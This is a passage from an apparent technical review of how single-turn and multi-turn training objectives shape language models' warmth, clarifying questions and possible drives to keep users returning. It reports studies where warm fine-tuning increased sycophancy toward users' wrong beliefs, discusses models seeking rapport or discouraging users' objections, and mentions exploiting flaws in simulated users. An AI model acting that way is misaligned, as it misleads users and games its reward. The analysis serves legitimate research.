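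To check that these behaviours matter to real people, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 participants talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. The system prompt contained instructions either to show the behaviours often or to avoid them. On average, participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The study did not measure whether participants trusted the model more or wanted to talk to it again, so it provides little evidence about rapport.

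*Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, by Kim, Bowler and Gatys, reports a larger survey of 21,000 five-turn conversations, run in spring 2026. The simulated users wanted different things, from advice to romance, and some had a vulnerability such as social isolation or low self-esteem. Empathy was the most common behaviour in all four models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o), and it more than doubled with emotionally vulnerable users. The models also suggested seeking help elsewhere more often to these users, which one would expect from a model simulating a caring professional more than from one acting only to keep the user talking.

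The models most often claimed to have feelings, a history or a body in role-play and romantic conversations, where the user had invited them to act as a character. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rates of such claims and of relationship-building, but also of setting boundaries, for instance by pointing out its limitations. Warmth and a willingness to keep some distance can therefore increase together.

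People's judgments of these behaviours were mixed. Kim and colleagues had employees of a US technology company rate 1,077 exchanges. The raters tended to find empathetic replies more helpful. They considered expressing a relationship with the user less appropriate for a model than for a person, but setting boundaries more appropriate.

### Fine-tuning models on warmer replies

These surveys can't show what learning a warm style does to a model, because the assistants differ in many other ways. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated the effect with an experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o make each reply warmer without changing its facts. They told GPT-4o to use the voice of a "closest and most supportive friend" and a tone "suggesting ongoing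 rapport", according to the instructions printed in an earlier version of the paper (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies. The conversations were fixed, so the training did not reward any effect on a user. The models nevertheless learned to write as if they had a relationship with the user. When asked a single trivia question about Scottish politics, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for "the mix-up earlier", although there had been no earlier exchange.

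The warm models also made more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the rise in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points. On plain questions with nothing personal added, the average rise was smaller, at 7.43 points. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user's message contained:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
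| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a wrong answer the user believes | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not change the gap significantly.

Several controls support the conclusion that warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
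- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points.
- **Cold fine-tuning.** Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Their error rates changed by between 3 points up and 13 points down.
- **Prompting.** Telling the original models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

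Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. Their tests also used questions with clear right answers, and messages that combine a factual question with a personal disclosure may be rare in practice.

Someone might agree with a sad person's mistake to protect a friendship, but this training never rewarded protecting one, and the researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep the facts of each reply unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation often go together in human writing, since people soften hard truths and tell white lies to preserve bonds. If so, training a model to sound like a close friend could also lead it to imitate a friend's reluctance to contradict. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

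### Telling a style from a drive

A model with a warm style writes warmly because the character it simulates would do so in that situation, whereas a model with a drive for rapport does it because of what it expects warmth to achieve. Such a drive is close to agency, which Marks and colleagues define as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred states.

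Imitation can pass on preferences as well as manners. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories about helpers whose body language suggested that they liked spreadsheet work and disliked giving emotional support, or the reverse. The helpers never stated these preferences, and their advice was equally good on both kinds of task. Given a choice between the two, the model chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after the first set of stories, 16% after the second, and 43% after neutral stories. A model could presumably acquire a preference for being liked in the same way, so finding that one seeks rapport would not prove that an objective had rewarded rapport.

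Four tests could help to tell a style from a drive to bring users back:

| Change to the conversation | What a warm style predicts | What a drive for return visits predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user will certainly return, cannot return, or has not decided | Similar warmth in each case, apart from fond goodbyes | Most warmth when the user is undecided |
| Warm remarks cost the model points on its task | Warmth falls once the model knows the cost | Some warmth remains where it could win a return visit |
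| Records show that this user comes back more often after curt replies | Replies stay warm | Replies become curt |
| The system prompt asks for an indifferent character | Efforts to bring the user back stop | Those efforts continue in some form |

The first test needs an undecided user because warmth can't change whether someone returns if they have already decided. The second test needs care because a strong habit of warmth could also persist despite a downside. For example, the warm models in the fine-tuning experiment lost accuracy, but nobody told them that warmth was causing errors or let them choose between warmth and accuracy.

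The third test separates a drive from a habit most clearly, because a model with a drive for return visits would have to give up its usual manner to get them. However, the model might also become curt because it treats the records as an instruction to do so. A fair comparison would therefore include a user who likes curt replies but has no way to return.

None of these studies ran the first three tests. AnthroBench and the survey by Kim and colleagues ended every conversation after five turns and did not vary whether the user might return. The fine-tuning experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much was at stake in getting an answer right, but not whether the relationship would continue.

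The evidence on the fourth test is partial. In *Story Imprinting*, changing the character changed which quirk the model showed, but the quirks were unrelated to keeping a user. Kim and colleagues found that an optimised system prompt reduced GPT-4.1-mini's expressions of a relationship by 4 percentage points, though they measured only its first reply. A model with a drive might also follow such an instruction and pursue return visits in less obvious ways. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have goals of its own that persist whichever character it simulates. A test for such goals would have to track the model's behaviour across many characters, including ones with no interest in being liked.

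## Preference training that scores one reply at a time

Unlike imitation, preference training scores the model's own words. The score usually covers one reply to a fixed conversation, which makes this a one-step bandit problem. Researchers call it a contextual bandit because the model bases its reply on the conversation so far.

### What the score counts

Let $h$ be a conversation history from a dataset $D$, $y$ the reply that the model $\pi$ writes, and $r(h, y)$ the score. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training maximises

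$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\, r(h, y) \,\big]$$

This formula does not include the user's next message, so the objective does not account for a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. A high score for the fourth reply does not raise the score of the second, even if the second made the fourth possible.

For a whole conversation, Li and colleagues write the objective in their survey as

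$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the conversation that unfolds when the user responds to the model's actual replies, and $u_t$ is the value of turn $t$. The single-turn objective keeps one term of this sum and takes the history from a file.

Within a reply, however, consequences do count. A standard way to compute the gradient for a reply of $n$ tokens is

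$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(h, y) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid h, y_{<i}) \right]$$

Preference training credits each token with the score of the whole reply, including the words after it. Suppose replies that open with "Yes" score 0.3 on average, and replies that open with "It depends" score 0.6. Training makes "It depends" more likely, even if people usually write "Yes" at that point. Next-token prediction would still favor "Yes", because it trains on text whose later words are already fixed. Preference training thus rewards a model for using earlier words to influence its later sentences.

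Developers may also train each new version of a model on fresh conversations collected with it. The model's current replies can then affect the conversation histories it is trained on in the next round. But each update still treats those histories as fixed and does not compare them with the ones other replies would have produced. As with retraining on a model's own conversations, any incentive to steer stays hidden unless an outer selection step reveals it.

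### A clarifying question that pays off one turn later

Suppose a user writes, "Can you shorten this report?" without saying how short it should be or who will read it. If the model guesses and writes a shorter version, that reply scores 0.7, but the guess is wrong and the user has to correct it, so the next turn scores 0.3. If the model asks who the readers are, the question scores only 0.4 because it doesn't yet give the user a shorter report, but the next turn scores 0.9.

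| Reply | Score now | Score next turn | Total | Total with discount factor $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | $0.7 + 0.3\gamma$ |
| Ask a question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | $0.4 + 0.9\gamma$ |

Single-turn training compares 0.7 with 0.4 and reinforces answering at once, although asking has the higher total. If training counted the next turn with discount factor $\gamma$, asking would win when

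$$0.4 + 0.9\gamma > 0.7 + 0.3\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > 0.5$$

Asking lowers the reward by 0.3 now and raises it by 0.6 later, so the later turn must count at least half as much as the present one for the gain to offset the loss. Single-turn training gives later turns no weight ($\gamma = 0$), so no later gain is large enough.

Delay weakens the incentive to ask. If the gain of 0.6 arrived $k$ turns later, asking would give the higher return only when $\gamma^k > 0.5$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, that holds for a delay of six turns but not seven. Trust often takes longer than that to produce a benefit, so even an objective that counts later turns may give a model little incentive to build it.

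Single-turn training can still teach the model what to do after it has asked a question. If the dataset contains conversations in which an assistant asked who would read a summary and the user answered, training will reward a good summary at that point, but it won't reward asking the question in the first place.

### How a longer horizon could enter anyway

The example assumes that a rater gives the question 0.4, but a rater who thinks ahead might score it higher. Suppose raters add to each reply's immediate merit a weight $w$ times the score they expect for the next turn. If their expectations are right, the question gets the higher score when $w > 0.5$, by the same arithmetic as before. The model then learns to ask questions because the raters looked ahead, even though the training objective covers only one turn.

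Raters seem to find it difficult to foresee how a reply will affect later turns. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) argues that annotators struggle to judge how useful a clarifying question is when they rank candidates for the next reply only, as is standard. The researchers instead had annotators answer each question and see how the model used the answer before stating a preference. On question-answering datasets, training on these "double-turn" preferences produced better answers than training on ordinary ones and taught models when asking was worthwhile. If raters already foresaw the next turn well, showing it to them should have made little difference. This evidence is indirect, however, and concerns factual questions, and it is probably harder to foresee whether a remark will earn someone's trust next week.

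Double-turn labels also change the incentive, because the annotator's answer to the question can now affect the score. The objective therefore covers one more user message.

Raters may also simply like warmth, without thinking about whether the user will return. A model trained on their ratings would become warmer and might build rapport, but the objective would reward only the wording. There is little evidence that this happens in preference training. The raters in the survey by Kim, Bowler and Gatys tended to find empathetic replies more helpful, which suggests that a reward model trained on similar people's ratings would favour empathy. However, those ratings were not used to train a model, and hired raters judge strangers' conversations, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button judge their own.

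A third possibility is that the model generalises from single replies to whole conversations, even though no objective rewarded it for doing so. Training that rewards helpful replies could produce a model that tries to help the user throughout the conversation, since the two usually go together in the training data. Similarly, a model that has learned to choose the first sentence of a reply to set up the last might also choose a reply to set up later ones.

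The nearest evidence comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviours such as a flattering tone. It ranks models by how often their replies violate a set of checks, both on opening turns and later in real conversations. For the 15 models tested in both settings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, but some models changed places considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth on opening turns to 11th and 14th in longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if human far more often.

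A model's manner in its first reply is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its manner later. The comparison provides little evidence about strategy, because each tested model continued a conversation that had already taken place, and its replies could not affect what the user wrote next. The finished models' training also differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show what single-turn training contributed.

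### An experiment with option letters

In 2022, Murphy and Megan looked for signs that fine-tuned models look ahead even within a reply. They compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained on next-token prediction, with InstructGPT, a series of models OpenAI fine-tuned from GPT-3 to follow instructions. Each prompt told the model to choose at random between two options. In a simplified example, option A was an insult followed by conspiracy theories, and option B was "Hi, I am here to help". The researchers recorded only the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token.

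Murphy and Megan ran 1,088 such prompts, along with 1,122 control prompts in which both options were toxic or both were helpful. All four sizes of GPT-3 gave the two letters nearly equal probability on average. Of the four InstructGPT models, all but Curie clearly favoured the letter of the helpful option. On the control prompts, the InstructGPT models showed almost no preference. The prompts combined about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so they advise treating their error bars as somewhat too narrow.

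Murphy and Megan later withdrew their reading of this result as foresight. The letter "A" is harmless, so avoiding it had seemed to require anticipating the offensive text that the model would have to write next. But that text already appears next to the letter in the prompt. A model could have learned to avoid any token associated with nearby toxic text, and it would then avoid "A" without predicting the text that follows.

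Most of the models had not been trained with reinforcement learning either. OpenAI clarified after the experiment that it had trained most of this series by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The training method for the smallest model, Ada, remained unclear. The experiment therefore can't show how reinforcement learning affects a model's horizon.

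Training on top-rated outputs uses ordinary next-token prediction, but like training on a score for the whole reply, it can reward looking ahead within a reply, because raters judged the whole output. Suppose a model begins half its replies one way and half another, and raters give full marks to 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Of the replies with full marks, 75% have the second opening, and a model trained to predict those replies will use it 75% of the time.

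Murphy and Megan proposed a better test. Some prompts would call for only an option's letter, while others would imply that the model should then repeat the option's text. A model that looks ahead should avoid the toxic option more strongly with the second kind of prompt. They had started this experiment when they published the post, but the post gives no results from it.

A commenter doubted that even this test would settle the matter. They argued that a base model told it is continuing a dialogue with an assistant that never says anything offensive should also avoid "A", because it predicts what such an assistant would write. Fine-tuning a model to behave that way without the instruction, or penalising offensive conversations, should have the same effect. The commenter saw no reason to call the model short-sighted in some of these cases and far-sighted in others. Murphy replied that the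 training matters, and that looking ahead is the more likely explanation if a model was trained on whole completions and nobody has told it to be inoffensive.

A positive result would also apply only to the rest of the current reply, which the single-turn objective already covers. It would not show whether the model chooses words for their effect on the user's next message.

### What happens when a task takes several turns

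If single-turn training favours immediate answers, models should answer too early when users reveal what they want gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces called shards. They split one school maths problem into five messages. In the first, the user asked how long before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. In later ones, the user added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

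A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one shard per turn. The experiment covered 600 instructions from six kinds of task and 15 models, with ten runs for each model and setting, or more than 200,000 conversations in all. To check that splitting the instructions had not lost information, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the shards at once as a bulleted list. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, were typical:

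| Task | Original instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. The average drop was 39% of the original score, compared with about 5% for the bulleted list. The models also became much less consistent. Across runs, their 90th-percentile scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did no better than the other models.

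Premature answers seem to be part of the cause. On code and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. This is a correlation, so harder or vaguer problems could account for some of it. On the database and tool tasks, models mostly attempted an answer in their first reply. Laban and colleagues also cite a finding by Herlihy and colleagues that GPT-4 tends to answer underspecified requests directly instead of asking about them. The models in these conversations still asked questions often enough that the simulated user had to choose which shard to reveal in response.

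Once a model has guessed, it tends to build on the guess. Answers grew longer as a conversation went on, and even fully correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction. In a later version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up as a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary chats. The scoring is generous, however, because a model could answer at every turn and received credit for its best attempt.

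Newer models have improved somewhat. In a rerun by Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse when given one shard per turn. Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok's by 0.164 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These figures count only the final reply, so they are not comparable with Laban's.

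*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also measured how much a model's earlier replies harm its later ones. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but tool use improved by 0.223 and code got worse by 0.133, so earlier replies can help as well as hurt. In a sample of conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single reply improved the outcome 64% of the time. Single-turn training ignores these effects because it scores each reply without counting how it changes later ones. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they don't measure how a reply affects later ones by changing what the user says.

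Conversation length alone does not cause the drop. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document two sentences at a time, neither model did noticeably worse, since each new message left the earlier sentences unchanged. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test in which users make follow-up requests, found modest declines in recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The actual declines may be smaller, because the judge could not see the tool results from earlier requests and might have marked correct reuse of them as unsupported.

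### Missing incentive or missing skill

The bandit analysis predicts premature answers, but a model might also answer early because it is bad at working out what to ask. The bulleted-list results show that the models can solve these problems when they have all the facts. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation and means that whatever the models lack concerns the conversation.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, argue that the gap comes from models' behaviour rather than their ability. They trained five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the models learned from example dialogues to hold back an answer or ask a question while information was missing. In the second, each model learned to end a conversation with the same answer its original version gave when it received all the shards at once. No stronger model supplied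 the answers. On school maths, the training closed 75 to 100% of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its original score with all the shards at once.

Neither stage rewarded the model for how a user responded to its questions. Developers can therefore correct much of the problem without a longer horizon, by training on example dialogues that show foresight. This doesn't show that the short horizon was harmless, and Chen and colleagues themselves blame standard training for rewarding the immediate reply. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and they too reject a lack of ability as the root cause.

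Instructions help much less than training does. When Laban and colleagues used the system prompt to warn models that the conversation would probably be underspecified and take several turns, scores rose by only about 1%. If models were able to handle such conversations and only lacked an incentive to, the instruction would probably have helped more. But a strong tendency to answer right away could also override an instruction, so this result doesn't settle whether models lack the ability or the incentive.

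The best evidence for a missing skill comes from a test of how well models ask for information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with known gaps and let them request one fact per turn. In one example, the model knows that an animal can swim, so it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are enough to tell them apart: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Because the researchers knew which facts each problem required, they could check whether a model had learned enough to answer, separately from whether its answer was right.

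The models, which included GPT-5, noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. Telling them the true number only slightly improved their choice of questions, and they often stopped asking too soon. They solved the same problems when given all the missing facts, so their difficulty was finding out what they needed. Simple reluctance to ask is an unlikely explanation, because the test neither penalized nor discouraged questions.

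The two explanations are compatible, and one may lead to the other. A model that earns 0.4 for a question and 0.7 for a guess will ask fewer questions during training, so it gets less practice at choosing good ones and at judging when it knows enough. The weak incentive would then leave the finished model less skilled at asking questions, even when a later task rewards them. This reading of the evidence so far is plausible, but developers publish too little about how they train commercial models for anyone to confirm it. Those models may also have had some training that takes later turns into account.

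The same caution applies to rapport, because all the tasks Laban and colleagues used have answers that a program or a judge can score, and their simulated user never loses patience or leaves. A more direct test of the incentive would be to train copies of one model on the same conversations and vary only how many later turns the reward counts. CollabLLM and REFUEL, two training methods that optimize for more than the next reply, allow comparisons closer to this test, as does Suh and colleagues' work on single-turn training and simulated users.

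## Rewards computed over a whole conversation

Developers can also score a conversation after it has finished, so that the credit for a reply depends on what follows it. To do this, they treat the conversation as a decision process with four parts:

- The state $h_t$ is the transcript up to and including the user's latest message.
- The action $y_t$ is the model's reply.
- The transition is the user's next message, which depends on the reply and extends the transcript to produce the next state.
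- The reward $R$ is a score for the finished transcript, such as 1 if the conversation solved the user's problem and 0 if it did not.

Single-turn training has no transition from one state to the next. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the user's goal to the state. The goal influences what the user writes, but the model has to infer it from the conversation. Two users with the same goal may also express it differently, which makes the transition hard to predict.

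### How a late reward reaches an early reply

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return from every turn is $R$. Reinforcement learning can then compare replies by their Q-values. A reply's Q-value is the average return when the model gives that reply and continues as it normally would:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid h_t,\ y_t,\ \text{later replies from } \pi\big]$$

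Suppose a medical assistant reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of conversations when it opens briskly and in 60% when it opens with a reassuring remark, because some patients then mention a symptom they would otherwise have withheld. The Q-values of the two openings are 0.5 and 0.6, so training favours the remark even if no judge scores it for warmth. The objective gives the assistant an incentive to put the patient at ease, since the remark raises the score only through what the patient does next.

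A Q-value also depends on how well the model handles the rest of the conversation. If the model ignored the extra symptom, the reassuring remark would not increase the reward. The incentive for a good early turn may therefore appear only after the model has learned to use the information that turn draws out.

Training has to estimate these averages from samples, and each conversation provides only one success or failure for all of its turns. Training needs about 200 conversations of each kind for the gap between 60% and 50% to be twice its standard error, and about 5,000 for a gap between 52% and 50%. A model can therefore fail to learn rapport even when the objective rewards it, because the effect of one friendly sentence is too small to detect among the other influences on the outcome. Credit assignment methods differ mainly in how they reduce this noise.

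### Comparing finished conversations

One way to score a whole conversation is to ask raters which of two conversations is better. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that raters often can't judge a turn on its own. For example, a seller who opens with a very high price may seem to have made a mistake until the sale goes through.

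In Shani and colleagues' method, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first. A second network, called a critic, learns to predict from a partial transcript how likely the conversation is to win the comparison. If a reply raises that prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, it gets credit for roughly the difference, however many turns remain. They prove that an idealised version of the method converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once a penalty for drifting from the starting model is included.

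The researchers tested the method without real students, using one model to play a teacher and another to play a student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher has to discover. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, judged the lessons, with instructions that favoured enthusiastic teachers and students who feel comfortable asking questions. It preferred the best multi-turn method to single-turn training 72% of the time for teachers with 770 million parameters, and 95% of the time for teachers with 3 billion. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so these figures measure how well each method learned that model's preferences.

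In another baseline, Shani and colleagues played out the conversations following two replies, had a judge compare the replies based on how the conversations turned out, and trained on the results as if they were ordinary single-turn preferences. The multi-turn methods still won 55% to 73% of comparisons with these models, this time according to a smaller judge. The researchers suggest that the labels became outdated because a reply's value changes as training changes how the teacher continues the conversation.

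They also trained a model to sell cars, with the sale price as the reward. The model learned only from comparisons between sales, but did almost as well as one that learned from the prices themselves (57.1 against 58.4 on the task's scale). The method does not require the reward to serve the person the model is talking to.

### Trying different replies at the same point

A critic is a second large network, which takes memory and can make training unstable. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid it by restarting conversations. Their method, REFUEL, has five steps:

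1. The current model talks with a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The program picks one turn at random, returns to that point and has the model write another reply.
3. The model and the simulated user continue the new branch to the end.
4. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies to match the difference in score.

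The conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so the difference between their scores is, on average, the difference between the two replies' Q-values. If the replies are $y$ and $y'$ and the scores $R$ and $R'$, training aims for

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid h)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

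where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. With $\eta = 1$, a lead of 0.7 would about double the odds of $y$ against $y'$. A single pair is still a noisy comparison, because chance affects everything after the branch, and each comparison costs a second conversation.

REFUEL also generates new conversations in every round. A model trained on stored transcripts learns to reply in situations that another model created, and its own conversations may go differently.

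Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with this method, using Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the original Llama-3-8B in 500 five-turn dialogues. The second model in the table was trained with the same update rule, also on new conversations, but only on the last turn of each.

| Win rate against the original model (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
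|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B trained with REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| 8B trained on the last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on every turn improved every reply but the first, by 0.8 to 4.8 points. The 8B model beat the 70B model only at turns four and five, and the 70B model still scored higher on average. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences at individual turns are weak evidence.

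A second experiment shows that training on whole conversations can improve a model without teaching it to influence the user. Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing dialogues and kept them the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL still did better than training on the last turn, with win rates of 82.8% against 80.2% on one dataset and 79.6% against 73.4% on another. An early reply could affect the score only by being good itself or by helping the model give better replies later.

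CollabLLM, the method that Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, developed, tries out the future of each candidate reply but follows it only a short way. The model and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two turns, and they do this three times. The reply's reward is the average score of the three results:

$$\text{reward}(y_t) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} R(h_t, y_t, f_i)$$

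Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th simulated continuation. The score $R$ adds a measure of task success to a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Scoring one reply takes up to six extra exchanges. The horizon is short, so a benefit that arrives three turns later does not count.

One of their cases is a real example similar to the clarifying question about shortening a report. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also deletes common words, which the user did not want, and the other first asks about such details. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward took into account two or three simulated future turns, the question scored much higher.

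Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document writing, coding and maths. Its task scores were on average 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than those of the original model prompted to ask questions. In maths, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity ratings rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for document writing, but the training reward had included an interactivity rating. Versions trained on immediate rewards did worse, even when those rewards included interactivity, so simulating future turns did help.

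The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 online workers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It reduced time by 15.6% compared with the prompted version. Participants' ratings of the original model fell between turns six and nine, whereas their ratings of CollabLLM kept rising. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

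Unlike most of this research, the study has results from real people. However, none of the three assistants had been trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon. Each person also had only one conversation, so a rising rating shows growing satisfaction with that session, but not necessarily trust that would last until another visit.

### Dividing one final score among the turns

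Group-relative training needs neither a critic nor branches. The model holds several complete conversations about the same task, and training compares the score of each one with the average for the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Everything the model wrote in conversation $k$ gets the same credit, $A_k$. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes this kind of training with a simulated user. As in fine-tuning on example dialogues, the update leaves out the user's messages.

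If two of four conversations succeed, each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure gets −1. A tactless remark in a successful conversation therefore gets +1. Such errors average out over many conversations, but slowly. If all four succeed or all four fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

*EIBench* (2026) raises the same problem for emotional conversations, where one reply may calm a user and another may upset them. Comparing alternative replies at each turn would be more precise, but the comparison is fair only if the replies follow the same history. *MICA* (2026) points out that the number of conversations then grows exponentially with the number of turns. Four alternatives at each of five turns would produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ conversations.

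*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also assigns credit to each of the model's turns based on the user's next reaction. A turn gets +1 if the simulated user then confirms something, supplies requested information or closes the conversation. It gets −1 if the user asks for clarification, objects or changes their mind. The method compares these marks within the group and adds them, at half weight, to the credit from the final score.

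On nine sets of customer service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. Most of the gain came from telecom tasks, and the 8B model's gain on those tasks disappeared when the researchers made the marks random. The additional credit counts only the next reaction. It also rewards agreement, so a model could gain by discouraging an objection that the user ought to make. Zhao and colleagues limit its weight partly because a model might exploit flaws in the simulated reactions.

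Wang and colleagues infer the credit for each turn from the outcomes alone. Their method, ITPO, trains a copy of the language model alongside the one that talks to users. The copy learns to give higher probability than the original to replies from successful conversations, and lower probability to replies from failed ones. A turn's score $S_t$ is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that reply, multiplied by a constant. Training requires the sum of these scores to predict the outcome, so turns that are typical of successful conversations score highly without anyone labelling them. A normalised version then divides the final reward among the turns:

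$$r_t = R \times \frac{e^{S_t/c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k/c}}$$

If three turns score 2, 0 and 1, and $c = 1$, they receive 67%, 9% and 24% of the reward. A smaller $c$ gives more of the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a larger $c$ makes the shares more equal.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks with simulated users, using group-relative training with different ways of dividing the reward:

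| Division of the reward | Maths tutoring (accuracy, %) | Document writing (similarity to the target text) | Medical advice (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares inferred by ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The random shares show that splitting up the reward does not help by itself. The inferred shares also matched human judgment fairly well. When three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, the inferred shares agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance.

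The method requires continually training a second model of the same size. Its scores are also based on correlations, whereas REFUEL and CollabLLM change a reply and observe the result. For example, a patient whose illness is easy to diagnose may lead the model to write a certain kind of reply, and the method could credit that reply for a success it did not cause.

### When withholding an answer pays

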